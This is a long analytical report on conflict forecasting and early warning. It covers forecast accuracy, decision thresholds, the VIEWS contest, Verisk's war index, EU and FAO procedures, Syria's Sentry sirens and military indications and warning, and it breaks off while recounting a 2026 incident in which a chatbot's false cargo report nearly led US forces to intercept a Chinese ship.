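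The length of the forecast period also matters. Iacus and colleagues found that 8.9% of map cells in Africa and the Middle East had at least one conflict death in the 12 months to July 2025. In an average month of the 1990–2017 data that Mittermaier and colleagues used for training, the share was below 0.4%. A supplier who switches from monthly to yearly forecasts will usually get more correct alarms even if the model is no better.

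### When a probability justifies action

Whether a precision of 14% is good enough depends on what a response costs and what it can achieve. Let q be the probability of conflict, C the cost of acting, L the loss if conflict breaks out, and e the chance that acting prevents it. Without action, the expected loss is qL. With action, the ministry pays C and still faces the conflicts it fails to prevent, so the expected total is C + q(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when

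q > C / (e × L)

The threshold for acting is 1 / (0.25 × 20) = 20% if acting costs 1, conflict would cost 20, and acting prevents conflict a quarter of the time. If conflict would cost 40, the threshold falls to 10%.

In the earlier example, responding to every alarm costs 57.5 and prevents a quarter of the 8 flagged conflicts, or 2. If each conflict causes a loss of 20, the policy saves only 40, so it loses money. If each causes a loss of 40, the policy saves 80 and is worth doing, even though about 50 of the 58 responses go to places where no conflict would have occurred.

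Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, applied the same reasoning to forecasts for 2005–2020. They assumed that an intervention costs $1 billion and a conflict $100 billion, which gives a threshold of 4% if interventions work a quarter of the time and 20% if they work one time in twenty. The cutoffs they found would have been cheapest in practice were 4.7% and close to 20%. The more effective policy meant about 25 interventions a month worldwide, and the less effective one about 10. They estimated savings of $13 trillion and $1 trillion respectively, but these totals depend on the assumed costs, and they acknowledge that good estimates of what prevention costs and achieves are hard to find.

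The formula also shows why setting a threshold is a political judgement. Two ministries could use the same model, agree on the cost and effectiveness of mediation, and see a 15% risk of war in the same country. If one puts the loss at 20 and the other at 40, the first does nothing and the second sends a mediator. They disagree only about how bad the war would be, which depends on whose losses they count. A ministry that counted only refugees reaching its own border would set a very high threshold for distant countries.

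If a ministry publishes its threshold, along with its estimates of cost and effectiveness, anyone can work out how much loss it assumed a war would cause. With a threshold of 20%, a cost of 1 and an effectiveness of 0.25, the assumed loss is 20. If the threshold is secret, the public sees only that a country at 15% received no warning, and cannot tell whether officials thought mediation would fail or cost too much, or whether they cared less about a war in that country. When a forecast triggers payments, someone at least has to write the threshold down.

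Some institutions have no fixed threshold. When the EU's senior managers choose ten priority countries, the effective cutoff depends on how many other countries are at high risk that year, so a country could drop off the list even if its own risk stayed the same.

The formula leaves out the harm that an intervention might do, and it works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If a ministry applies a 20% threshold to scores that are twice as high as they should be, its effective threshold is a 10% risk.

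### Continuing wars and new ones

Forecasting next month's deaths in a country at war is much easier than forecasting the first deaths in a country at peace. Mueller and Rauh tested both in more than 190 countries, using only information available at the time of each monthly forecast. They defined an onset as any month with a conflict death that followed a month without one.

The risk of renewed violence was close to 40% just after violence ended. It fell to about 0.5% after two years and 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of onsets came within two years of earlier violence, so a model can score very well just by flagging countries that have recently been at war.

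| Inputs | AUC, all onsets | AUC, onsets after at least ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In countries that have long been at peace, forecasts based on conflict history score 0.53, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. News topics still improve forecasts for these countries, though they appear to add nothing in the results for all onsets.

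An AUC of 0.79 is respectable, but the low base rate makes it hard to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model catches half of the onsets in these countries and flags 10% of the peaceful months. With a base rate of 0.2%, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. By the formula above, an alarm would then justify a response only if the loss times the effectiveness is more than 100 times the cost. A request for an extra embassy report might meet that condition, but a peacekeeping mission almost certainly would not.

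Mueller and Rauh's model missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020. In Tunisia and Cameroon, its estimate of the risk rose above the intervention threshold long before the violence began. Strict monthly scoring counts each of those early warnings as a false alarm, though a diplomat might have found them the most useful.

These results broadly support the view of UNDP's Corrado Scognamillo that public models help only once conflict is under way. But models that use the news can rank peaceful countries by risk of conflict better than chance. That ranking could help an analyst decide where to look first, but it does not reliably predict that a war will start.

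### The VIEWS prediction challenge

A good way to test forecasters is to make them commit to their forecasts before the events happen, so that they can't adjust their models to fit the results. The VIEWS team did this in its 2023/24 forecasting contest. Contestants submitted their final forecasts in late June 2024, using data up to April, and the organisers posted them with a preprint at the start of the 12-month forecast period. Contestants also produced forecasts for every year from 2018 to 2023, which are back-tests because the outcomes were already known.

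The organisers compared the entries with benchmarks that need almost no modelling. At country level, the benchmarks had these average scores for 2018–2023:

| Benchmark | Forecast for each country | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No deaths | 56.84 |
| Last month | About as many deaths as in the latest month of data | 158.16 |
| Conflictology | The country's last 12 monthly counts, all equally likely | 49.36 |
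| Bootstrap | Random draws from all countries over the past 20 years | 56.17 |

The last-month benchmark failed mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679 and the zero forecast scored 54. The likely reason is Ethiopia, where fighting was heavy in October 2022, the latest month of data, and a ceasefire followed in November. Conflictology did best overall, but in 2022 even the zero forecast narrowly beat it.

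In an earlier VIEWS contest, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. In the later one, PRIO listed the Munich centre's models among the next contenders behind Conflictology for map cells in February 2025, and by the end of the forecast period they ranked first among the entries. The ranking doesn't show how far they beat the benchmarks over those 12 months, because the detailed comparison by Mittermaier and colleagues covers 2018–2023.

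Their margin over the best benchmark in that comparison was about 0.007 points. To gauge how much that mattered, Mittermaier and colleagues created artificial forecasts and moved some of the predicted violence to the wrong cells. Misplacing 10% of it worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027 points. By that measure, a gain of 0.007 points is a real but modest improvement, similar to placing another 3% or 4% of the violent cell-months correctly.

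The choice of countries and years to score can change which forecast ranks first. When Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their main model against five benchmarks country by country, it came fifth on CRPS, and the benchmark that forecasts zero deaths everywhere came first. The model always gives violence a small probability, so it scores slightly worse than the zero forecast in every peaceful country, and 32 of the 80 countries had no deaths in any test year. When the researchers counted only countries and years with violence, the model came first.

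The model was better at predicting where people would die than when. It also missed badly in some places. For one cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the simulated outcomes for 2018 were zero, but a significant number of people died there.

Researchers also disagree about whether complexity improves forecasts at all. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, found that models using only recent violence matched or beat more complex ones across several countries, and that adding data on slow-changing conditions often made forecasts worse. They argue that violence leads to more violence, so its recent course contains most of the information a model can use. This is consistent with the success of Conflictology.

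### Verisk's 66% for Iran

In late May 2026 Verisk, a company best known for modelling natural catastrophes for insurers, released a Predictive War Index to its clients. Its algorithm, trained on political, economic and social data from 1995 to 2022, estimates the chance of war in a country over the next 12 months. According to Naik, Verisk's back-test showed that in early January, before the war began on 28 February, the index would have given Iran a 66% chance of war.

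Ending the training data in 2022 was sensible because it kept the algorithm from learning from the war it was supposed to predict. But Verisk announced the result three months after the war began, so its staff may already have known the outcome when they chose the inputs, settings or definition of war. People who try several versions of a model tend to prefer the one that gets a famous case right.

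It is also unclear how difficult this forecast was. ACLED's *Q&A* (2026), published the day before the war, noted that Iran had fought Israel eight months earlier, that the ceasefire had left their disputes unresolved, and that the United States had massed forces nearby. Some of that build-up may have come after early January, but the war with Israel came before it. A crude rule that flagged every country with a war in the past year would also have flagged Iran.

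An outsider would need several things to check the claim, and Naik reports none of them:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The definition of war | A few air strikes might count as a success |
| Scores for all countries in early January | If 12 countries scored about 66%, around eight should be at war within a year |
| Iran's scores for earlier months | A figure that had been near 66% for years would not have been a new warning |
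| The input data as they stood in January | Later revisions could include information that nobody had at the time |
| The versions Verisk tried | One success among many attempts is weak evidence |
| The share of wars in the training data | An artificial mix of cases can inflate the probabilities |

The last item could change the figure greatly. Suppose Verisk had trained the index on equal numbers of war and peace cases without correcting for it, while the real base rate was 2%. Correcting the score would mean dividing the odds of 66 to 34 by 49, which would reduce the 66% to about 4%. There is no evidence that Verisk made this mistake, but a client could not rule it out from the published number.

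Verisk also says that another of its models, launched in October 2023, predicted six of the seven government collapses since then, including the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria and the removal of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. This claim may be stronger than the one about Iran because Verisk launched the model before the events. But six out of seven is only the model's recall, the share of collapses it predicted. The share of its alarms that were right would be 75% if it flagged 8 countries in total, but only 10% if it flagged 60.

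Verisk could settle most of these doubts by depositing each month's scores for every country with an outside body, which would publish them a year later. Anyone could then compare the scores with what happened, and Verisk could still sell early access to them.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Even a complete and accurate record of past forecasts can mislead, because people may have acted on the forecasts. If a ministry receives a warning, sends a mediator and prevents a war, the warning counts as a false alarm.

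Preventing conflicts that a model correctly flagged lowers its measured precision and recall. In the example of 1,000 country-months, the model flagged 8 of 10 coming conflicts. If the ministry responds to every alarm and prevents a quarter of the flagged conflicts, 6 alarms still count as correct. Measured precision falls from 14% to about 10%, and recall falls from 80% to 75% because the model flagged 6 of the 8 conflicts that still occur. If the ministry prevents three-quarters of the flagged conflicts, precision falls to about 3% and recall to 50%.

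The damage can continue when the team retrains the model. The new training data contain dangerous situations followed by peace, with no sign that anyone intervened, so the model may learn to give similar situations lower scores. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey of the problem in machine learning, covers both these self-negating predictions and self-fulfilling ones. For example, if insurers raised their prices for a country because Verisk's index flagged it, the country could lose trade, which could add to the risk and make the index look accurate. United Nations University's *Governing the Invisible* calls this kind of feedback "endogenous risk loops". Mueller and Rauh assume there is no such feedback when they estimate savings.

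The distortion is probably small for most public forecasts, since early warnings often prompt no response. An operator who explains a false alarm as successful prevention should be able to say who acted, when, and what they did.

With a log of responses, evaluators could score the unanswered warnings separately. This would only partly solve the problem, because officials presumably respond to the warnings they find most convincing. The unanswered warnings would therefore tend to be weaker, and the model would look worse than it is.

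Evaluators can also record near misses. Mueller and Rauh's model rated Lesotho as high risk during its political crisis in 2014, when gunfire accompanied an alleged coup attempt. UCDP recorded no conflict deaths, so the warning counts as false. Counting such cases separately would be fairer, provided that evaluators define a near miss before they see the results. Otherwise an operator could label almost any false alarm a near miss.

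The most convincing remedy is to compare similar places that did and did not receive help. Schincariol suggests finding them by using ShapeFinder to match patterns of violence. Evaluators could also compare countries just above a ministry's threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 20%, countries at 19% and 21% should be much alike except that only the second group gets a response, so a difference in how many go to war is evidence of what the response achieved. Evaluators would need to know the threshold, and because few countries are that close to it in any year, they might need decades of data to get a clear answer. For cheap measures such as extra monitoring, a ministry could get an answer sooner by choosing at random which borderline countries receive them.

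## How civilian institutions turn forecasts into decisions and payments

The way an institution turns a score into a decision largely determines how much it records about its response to a warning. In most foreign ministries and UN offices, officials weigh the forecast alongside other material and then decide. Some aid programmes agree in advance on a trigger, a score at which they release a fixed sum for a fixed plan. A few alarm systems set off sirens as soon as they detect a threat, before any official has considered it.

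### The EU's route from ranking to action plan

*Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023), written by the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, sets out a procedure that relies on officials' judgement. They choose countries, pick a type of analysis, carry it out and follow it up.

Staff begin with a risk scan, supplementing the GCRI ranking with intelligence assessments, ACLED's data and other public risk indices. A country should normally be in one of the GCRI's top three categories. The lowest of these is "moderate-low", so this requirement excludes only countries that the model rates as fairly safe. Staff also consider the EU's interests and leverage, whether the EU could do something useful in the country, and whether it already runs aid programmes there.

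From this they propose up to 20 countries or regions, excluding any analyzed in the past three years. Departments comment in writing, and directors then meet to cut the list to 10 at most. Managers above the directors approve the list and notify the EU's delegations (its embassies). During the year, departments can request up to five more priorities, for example before a risky election. These requests don't have to be based on the ranking, so in a busy year a third of the priorities could come from outside it.

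The type of analysis depends on how close the violence is. When the risk is latent, staff assess ten areas, such as the rule of law and relations between social groups, and look for ways to prevent conflict in the medium and long term. When violence is imminent or under way, they focus on the people involved, the causes and possible scenarios. In both cases the delegation works with headquarters, member states' embassies and sometimes outside experts, often in workshops. It then drafts an action plan with recommendations and deadlines. Officials monitor each priority for two years.

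| Step | What a model contributes | What officials record |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scan | A ranking and a risk category for each country | A list of up to 20 proposed priorities |
| Choice of priorities | One consideration among several | A note of the final choice, but not necessarily the reasons |
| Joint analysis | Background data | An action plan, normally marked "EU Limited" (sensitive but unclassified) |
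| Follow-up | No set role | A report, two years after the plan, on progress with its recommendations |

The records are fullest at the later steps, where models matter least. The procedure doesn't require the directors to record why they drop a country when they cut the list from 20 to 10. A reviewer with access to the files could find out what the EU did about Chad, for example, but perhaps not why it passed over a country with a higher score.

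The two-year report is close to the log of responses that evaluators need, but it measures whether people carried out the recommendations. A delegation could complete all of them, and war could still break out in the country.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2024), counts 70 reports from the system between 2020 and 2024, but it is harder to establish what happened after each one. According to Bressan, delegations have to report on their actions but usually get no extra money and no binding instruction to follow the recommendations. Bressan considers this the system's greatest weakness.

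Bressan also notes that the EU's modellers preferred false alarms to underestimating a risk. That is sensible when an alarm only puts a country on a list for discussion, but it would be expensive if each alarm released money.

### What officials say they use

At the Commission's workshop in March 2025, EU staff presented a survey of the participating policymakers. Most respondents used quantitative data regularly, but their use of AI tools was low. Schvitz and colleagues report three main reasons: limited access to relevant data and tools, a lack of training and expertise, and doubts about the quality and reliability of the data. Respondents were also short of time and wanted tools that would automate some of the work and fit into the reports and briefings they already write.

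The respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on data and conflict warning, so they probably use data more than officials in general do. The distinction between "quantitative data" and "AI tools" may also be unclear, since an official who reads the GCRI ranking every year is using a model's output but might well describe it as data.

Speakers at the workshop gave other reasons why forecasts have little influence. One said that policymakers had paid little attention to early forecasts from random forests. Panellists pointed out that officials who see a high number immediately ask who is fighting, where, and how many people are affected, and most models cannot provide all of that information. Some decision-makers trust intelligence from human sources more than forecasts. Users also wanted to know the cost of doing nothing, which the British foreign ministry's model is meant to estimate.

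Forecasters often do not know how officials use their work. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, says that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, but that political sensitivities usually prevent the team from learning how. CORDIS's *Using machine learning to identify political violence and anticipate conflict* describes a UN office that displays VIEWS forecasts beside other information on an internal dashboard.

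On the funder's form, PRIO rated how far the project had informed decisions about money at 3 out of 5 ("moderate extent"), while explaining that it could not know exactly what role the forecasts played. It had better figures for access. On one UN data platform, more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS datasets over 5,500 times in 2025. These figures don't show whether users looked at the forecasts before making decisions.

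### Money that a trigger releases

Anticipatory action is aid that arrives before a predicted disaster. The people involved settle the forecast threshold, the funding and the plan in advance. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the agency announces an activation and the money goes to the people who carry out the plan, without anyone having to write a funding appeal first.

In Bangladesh in 2020, flood forecasts led to payments of $53 each to 23,000 families about a week ahead of the flooding. In 2019, help had arrived more than 100 days after the worst of the flooding. Torero Cullen, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, cites the 2020 payments in *FSFC* as evidence that small sums can help if they come early. When Hurricane Melissa approached Haiti in October 2025, a trigger prompted the government and its partners to send warnings to 3.5 million people and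 cash to nearly 50,000, according to allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes*.

Some programmes use parametric insurance, which pays a set amount when observed or forecast conditions, such as rainfall, cross a threshold, without anyone assessing the losses. Scherer describes a policy for the governments of Malawi and Zambia that pays early in the growing season if the drought forecast is bad enough. The policy first paid out in February 2025.

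Almost all pre-arranged humanitarian funding is for extreme weather. From January to September 2026, the World Food Programme (WFP) used $46.2 million of it to help more than 1.5 million people ahead of floods, storms and droughts. allAfrica's *At COP31, World Food Programme Urges Use of Innovative Finance* (2026) puts such funding at under 2% of humanitarian finance worldwide. In November 2026, six UN agencies launched a platform to expand it, aiming to protect 75 million people by 2030, but allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31* mentions only climate shocks and natural hazards. Even in Syria, the parametric insurance examined in CSIS's *Disaster Risk Financing in Fragile Contexts* covers drought but not war.

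### Why conflict is harder than drought

The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, has studied whether conflict forecasts could serve as triggers. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data found "insufficient justification for exclusively relying on conflict prediction models". The reasons given in *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action* include the models' poor performance in predicting new conflicts and the unclear link between predicted conflict and humanitarian need. For example, fifty deaths in a desert battle between two armies may displace nobody, while fifty deaths in a market town may cause all its residents to flee.

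Conflict deaths are also harder to measure than rainfall. Satellites can estimate rainfall over a whole country within days, without local cooperation. Counts of conflict deaths depend on reporters and witnesses, whom an armed group can threaten, and the counts change for months afterwards.

People can also react to a conflict trigger in ways that a drought programme rarely has to plan for. A government might object to a UN agency announcing that war is likely in one of its provinces. It might also have a reason to exaggerate the danger if it benefits from the payment. Armed groups may tax or steal the cash that agencies hand out. These problems do not make conflict triggers impossible.

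Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* argues that displacement models can take on the narrower task of finding places where the known causes of earlier displacement are getting worse, rather than predicting entirely new crises. On this view, an agreed plan and the money are still missing. Start Network's *Anticipating Conflict* reviews a fund for aid organisations that has already supported some action before expected displacement and election violence. Elections are relatively easy to prepare for because their dates are known. Staff at aid organisations raise the alerts and decide on them, so the fund still relies on human judgement, but the money is ready in advance.

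*Expanding Forecast Based Action* (Wagner and Jaime, 2020) explores the use of forecast-based action in conflict and warns that it cannot be a stand-alone solution. A payment may help a family leave before shelling starts, but it does not prevent the shelling.

### FAO's planned facility

The most ambitious attempt to include conflict is FAO's facility for shock-driven food crises. *The Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility* (FAO, 2025) lists conflict among 12 major risks that the facility would cover. FAO is seeking an initial $100 million, about half for a cash reserve for frequent events and the rest to buy reinsurance for rare ones.

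The design depends on return periods, the average number of years between events of a given size. An event with a 25-year return period has a 4% chance of happening in any year. The facility would pay for more frequent events in cash and insure against rarer ones. In Torero Cullen's example, $53 million buys up to $745 million of reinsurance at a premium of 7.11%. Each insured event has at most a 4% chance of happening in a year, so the insurer would be charging well above the expected payout.

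Decades of records make these calculations possible for storms. Torero Cullen describes a rule for Haiti under which the facility would pay when a cyclone of category 3 or above affects more than 500,000 people. At least six storms between 1963 and 2016 would have met this condition.

Applying the method to war is much harder. A hurricane last year is little help in predicting one this year, but a country's risk of renewed violence depends heavily on how recently it was at war. An insurer therefore has no stable return period for conflict to put into a contract, and would have to change the price with the country's recent history. Cover would then be most expensive for the countries most likely to need it.

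VIEWS is working with FAO on the conflict part. It keeps a public code repository for an index of conflict spikes that it intends to use as a trigger for parametric insurance. Simon Polichinel von der Maase of VIEWS presented preliminary research on turning conflict forecasts into such triggers at a conference at FAO's headquarters in Rome on 20 April 2026.

#### Does any conflict forecast release money by itself?

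Torero Cullen writes that the facility's "automatic" system releases funds when it detects an imminent drought, cyclone or conflict. The same article also says that committees authorise payments within hours of a trigger, using budgets approved in advance, and FAO describes an expert committee that manages the cash. "Automatic" therefore seems to mean that a model triggers the process but people still approve the spending. Their approval could be a real check or a formality, depending on whether the committee can refuse and how often it does.

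The facility's status is also unclear. Report.az's *FAO introduces financing mechanism for food crises* (2025) reported its launch on 2 July 2025, but PRIO wrote in February 2026 that the facility had not been launched and that PRIO's part was still in research and development. Both can be right if FAO had announced the facility but not yet opened it for payments.

No public account from FAO, PRIO or VIEWS describes a conflict forecast that releases money without human approval, though such an arrangement might exist in a private contract. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Bermuda Risk Summit 2026* (2026) reports that insurers are discussing parametric cover for war, partly because ordinary policies often exclude war and damage in a war zone is hard to assess. Such cover would more likely pay after an attack than on a forecast of one.

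### When a payout rule goes wrong

Basis risk is the gap between what a trigger measures and what people suffer. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) treats it as a matter of trade-offs when forecasts are uncertain. In a hypothetical example of these trade-offs, an aid fund has insurance that pays $5 million whenever a model forecasts more than 50 conflict deaths in a province over the next three months.

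| Quarter | Forecast deaths | Actual deaths | People displaced | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 64 | 71 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| April–June | 58 | 0 | 0 | $5 million |
| July–September | 47 | 160 | 60,000 | None |
| October–December | 12 | 6 | 45,000 | None |

The rule works in the first quarter. In the spring, the two sides agree to a truce after the forecast comes out, so the insurer pays even though there is no violence. In the summer, the forecast is just below the threshold, and the fund gets nothing for the worst fighting of the year. Half the year's money arrives in a quarter without violence, and 105,000 of the 135,000 displaced people flee in quarters without a payout.

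In the autumn, the rule fails even though the forecast is reasonably accurate. A militia threatens to burn several villages, and nearly everyone leaves before it arrives. Few people die, as the model predicted, but 45,000 need shelter, and a more accurate forecast of deaths would not have helped them.

The fund could lower the threshold to 45, which would have produced a payout in the summer. But the insurer would also pay out more often in quiet quarters, so the premium would rise. To catch the autumn displacement, the threshold would have to be below 12, and the insurer would pay out almost all the time. Adding a separate trigger for displacement would be better.

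The contract could instead pay on recorded deaths. This would avoid the spring payout and cover the summer, but the money would come after people had died. The contract would also have to specify which count applies. If 60 people die and the first release of data includes only 80% of them, the recorded figure is 48 and the insurer owes nothing, though the final count might show 60 a year later.

Model updates create a similar problem. VIEWS has already replaced its main model more than once. If a new version lowered forecasts for this province by 10%, a forecast of 54 would become about 49 and fall below the payout threshold, even though the danger was the same. The contract needs to tie payouts to one version of the model or require someone to reset the threshold after each update.

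Despite these faults, a payout rule is easier to check than the EU's procedure. Anyone with the contract and the archived forecasts can work out whether the insurer should have paid. People displaced in the autumn could at least point to the clause that excluded them, whereas people in a country that directors drop from a confidential list don't know they were considered.

### Sentry in Syria

A warning can also go directly to the people in danger. From 2016, the technology company Hala Systems ran Sentry in opposition-held areas of Syria. Sentry warned civilians of air strikes that might be minutes away, so it is closer to tactical military warning than to the monthly forecasts of VIEWS.

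Observers on the ground entered sightings of military aircraft into a phone app, including the type, location and direction. Acoustic sensors provided further detections. Software compared each flight with earlier ones to estimate where the aircraft was going and when it would arrive. It then sent warnings through messaging services and sirens, with too little time for a committee to meet first.

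Hala has reported that the system typically gave people several minutes' warning and reduced casualties under heavy bombardment. Some benefit is plausible, since several minutes is long enough to reach a basement. The size of the reduction is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the same strikes would have done without sirens. Suppose average deaths per strike fell from 2 to 1.5 after the sirens were installed. The warnings might explain this 25% fall, but many residents may also have left, built shelters or learned to recognise the aircraft by ear. The air force may also have changed its targets or weapons.

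A fairer test would compare strikes on the same towns in the same months, with and without a working siren. Power or equipment failures might provide such cases by chance. Evaluators would also need to count the warnings that were not followed by a strike, since residents who hear too many of them may stop taking shelter.

A false alarm usually means a few minutes in a basement, while a missed strike can kill people, so it makes sense to sound a siren even when a strike on that town is fairly unlikely. A false alarm that sends $5 million to the wrong province is far more expensive, which is one reason to have a person approve the payment.

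Residents could judge whether the software was useful to them without understanding it, because they soon learned whether a strike had followed. They could not assess how it chose which towns to warn, but publishing every detail could have helped an air force find the observers or avoid the sensors.

### Why warnings go unanswered

A Syrian family with a shelter can act on a siren immediately, but a warning about next year's war needs someone with a budget to act on it. The two broad views of the gap between warning and response are that better models will close it and that politics and money are the obstacle.

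Monnier and colleagues mainly take the second view. They attribute the disconnect to an aversion to acting, "not a problem of weak evidence", and trace that aversion to poor incentives and a low tolerance for risk. Existing crises take up the attention and money that a possible one would need. Mandates are vague, and few institutions have agreed on what level of risk should lead to action. In some places nobody has the staff or transport to respond quickly. One of the four authors, Robert Muggah, also co-wrote the 2022 review that blamed political will, so the two sources are not fully independent.

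Hunger warnings strongly support this view. On 27 November 2026, FAO and WFP named Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as the places of highest concern. All five had appeared repeatedly on the agencies' list since 2022. Humanitarian aid to them fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Conflicts, El Nino worsening hunger* (2026). It is very unlikely that governments cut this aid because the warnings were unclear.

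Bressan also reports that EU spending on prevention in Georgia did not respond to outside warnings before the 2008 war, and that the EU made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the 2012 crisis. Both cases show spending that followed news coverage. They do not show that the EU's current warning system failed, because the Commission dates that system to 2014.

Incentives help explain why donors may not fund prevention even when its estimated returns are high. Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund paper that estimates a return of $26 to $75 on each dollar spent on prevention in countries without previous conflict, and up to $103 in countries with it. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about what prevention achieves. Even if they are right, most of the benefit goes to people in the country at risk, often years later, while the cost comes out of a donor's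 current budget. Ministers also have difficulty showing voters that the spending prevented a war.

But Bressan thinks it is too easy to blame every failure on political will. Decision-makers cannot be expected to act on vague warnings from unclear sources, and warnings work better when they come from someone credible who understands the choices a minister faces. Many alarms for long-peaceful countries prove false, so an official who ignores most of them may be acting reasonably.

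Monnier and colleagues call for better tools as well as political reform. They say that current systems often miss causes such as falling trust in the state, and that many give warning only once a crisis is imminent. Participants at the Commission's workshop pointed out that there is no structured database of past policies and their results, so a correct forecast of violence still does not show whether a jobs programme or a power-sharing deal would be more likely to prevent it.

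The two explanations probably apply to different situations. In Sudan or Yemen the danger is obvious, and a more accurate forecast would add little without money to respond. In a country that has been peaceful for decades, false alarms would hamper even a willing and well-funded ministry. Better models could help there, provided they also give some idea of what is going wrong.

FAO's facility could test this if it covers conflict when it opens, because the money and plans would already be in place. If help then arrived before the fighting, that would suggest that the lack of committed funds was the main obstacle. If the trigger kept releasing money to the wrong places, the problem would be the models. Either result would be useful only if FAO published every trigger, including those the committee overruled.

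## How military warnings lead to armed action

A false alarm in an aid programme wastes money, but acting on a false military warning can kill people or even start a war. Commanders therefore need to know how strong the evidence is and whether they could undo their response.

Armed forces call their version of early warning "indications and warning". Analysts list the steps an opponent would probably take before attacking, such as moving fuel forward, setting up field hospitals or cancelling leave. They watch for these steps, called indicators, and issue a warning when enough of them appear. Software can help by counting vehicles in satellite images or picking out unusual radio traffic.

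An indicator is useful only if it appears more often before an attack than at other times. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change the estimated risk:

odds after = odds before × P(indicator | attack) / P(indicator | no attack)

Suppose analysts start from a 2% risk of attack, which is odds of 2 to 98. They see a field hospital, which would appear before 80% of attacks but also in 10% of quiet periods, when armies hold exercises. The odds are multiplied by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the risk rises to about 14%. If they then see fuel convoys, with a ratio of 5, it rises to about 45%. That second increase is correct only if the convoys are separate evidence. If the army always sends fuel with its field hospitals, the convoys add nothing and the risk stays at about 14%. A commander who sees only the 45% figure cannot tell whether the analysts, or their software, allowed for this.

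Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) report in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that people still did most of this work in the American and British intelligence services in 2025. They see an advantage in that, because an analyst can explain an assessment and it is clear who is accountable for it. But people are slower, and they can misread a source or not know that it exists. The clarity is also mostly for insiders, since a minister can question the analyst but the public cannot see the classified evidence.

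### From closer watching to a strike

Strategic warning is meant to give policymakers time to choose between diplomacy, deterrence and military measures. An alert from a machine, especially a tactical one, usually has a more immediate effect. The usual responses, from the easiest to undo to the hardest, are:

| Response | Example | Can commanders undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More collection | Sending a drone to look | Yes, within hours | Gaps in coverage elsewhere; an opponent who saw the drone |
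| Higher alert state | Recalling crews and arming aircraft | Yes, within hours or days | An opponent who has also raised its alert |
| Movement of forces | Sending a warship towards the area | Yes, until the two sides meet | Opposing forces closer together |
| Strike | Firing missiles | No | Deaths, and perhaps retaliation |

The harder a response is to undo, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Let q be the probability that the warning is right, B the harm that the response avoids if so, and H the harm it does if the warning is wrong. The response is worthwhile when qB is greater than (1 − q)H, or

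q > H / (B + H)

If sending a drone avoids 20 units of harm when an attack is coming and does 1 unit of harm when it is not, sending it is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If a pre-emptive strike would avoid 60 units of harm but do 90 when mistaken, the threshold is 60%. A 14% risk of attack is therefore enough to justify sending the drone, but even a 45% risk would not justify the strike.

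The formula treats each response as a separate choice, but one response can change the evidence for the next. Extra drones will find more indicators even if the opponent's behavior hasn't changed. If the analysts estimated their ratios from periods of normal surveillance, they will overestimate the risk. Raising the alert state can have a worse effect, because the opponent may notice and prepare to defend itself, and many defensive preparations look the same as preparations for an attack.

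### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

The US military used an AI system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry and a company's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence of AI's "clear advantages" in forecasting. Yet they conclude in the same study that no current AI system can reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints.

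Both claims can be true, because insurgent attacks are much more common than invasions. Frequent attacks give a model more examples to learn from and make its alarms more reliable. The model in the earlier example, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, had a precision of 14% when conflict broke out in 1% of cases. If insurgents attacked a given district in 10% of weeks, the same model's precision would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. Success in predicting Taliban attacks is therefore weak evidence that a similar system could predict a new war.

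Such a system's measured accuracy also depends on how large an area and how long a period each alert covers, so evaluators need to set both before the alert goes out.

They also need to know what the alert led to. A patrol sent in response might have deterred the attack, making a correct alert look false. A drone could have helped analysts record a small attack they would otherwise have missed, making the system look more accurate than it was.

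Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts compare several models and treat each output as a data point rather than as "finished intelligence" (an assessment ready for decision-makers). An incident in spring 2026 showed why that distinction matters.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. The error came from a chatbot that an analyst had used, not from a forecasting model or an early warning system. But the chatbot's answer reached commanders through the same kind of handoffs as a forecast does.

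#### From query to boarding party

The original information about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) from government holdings, then misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then sent the report out.

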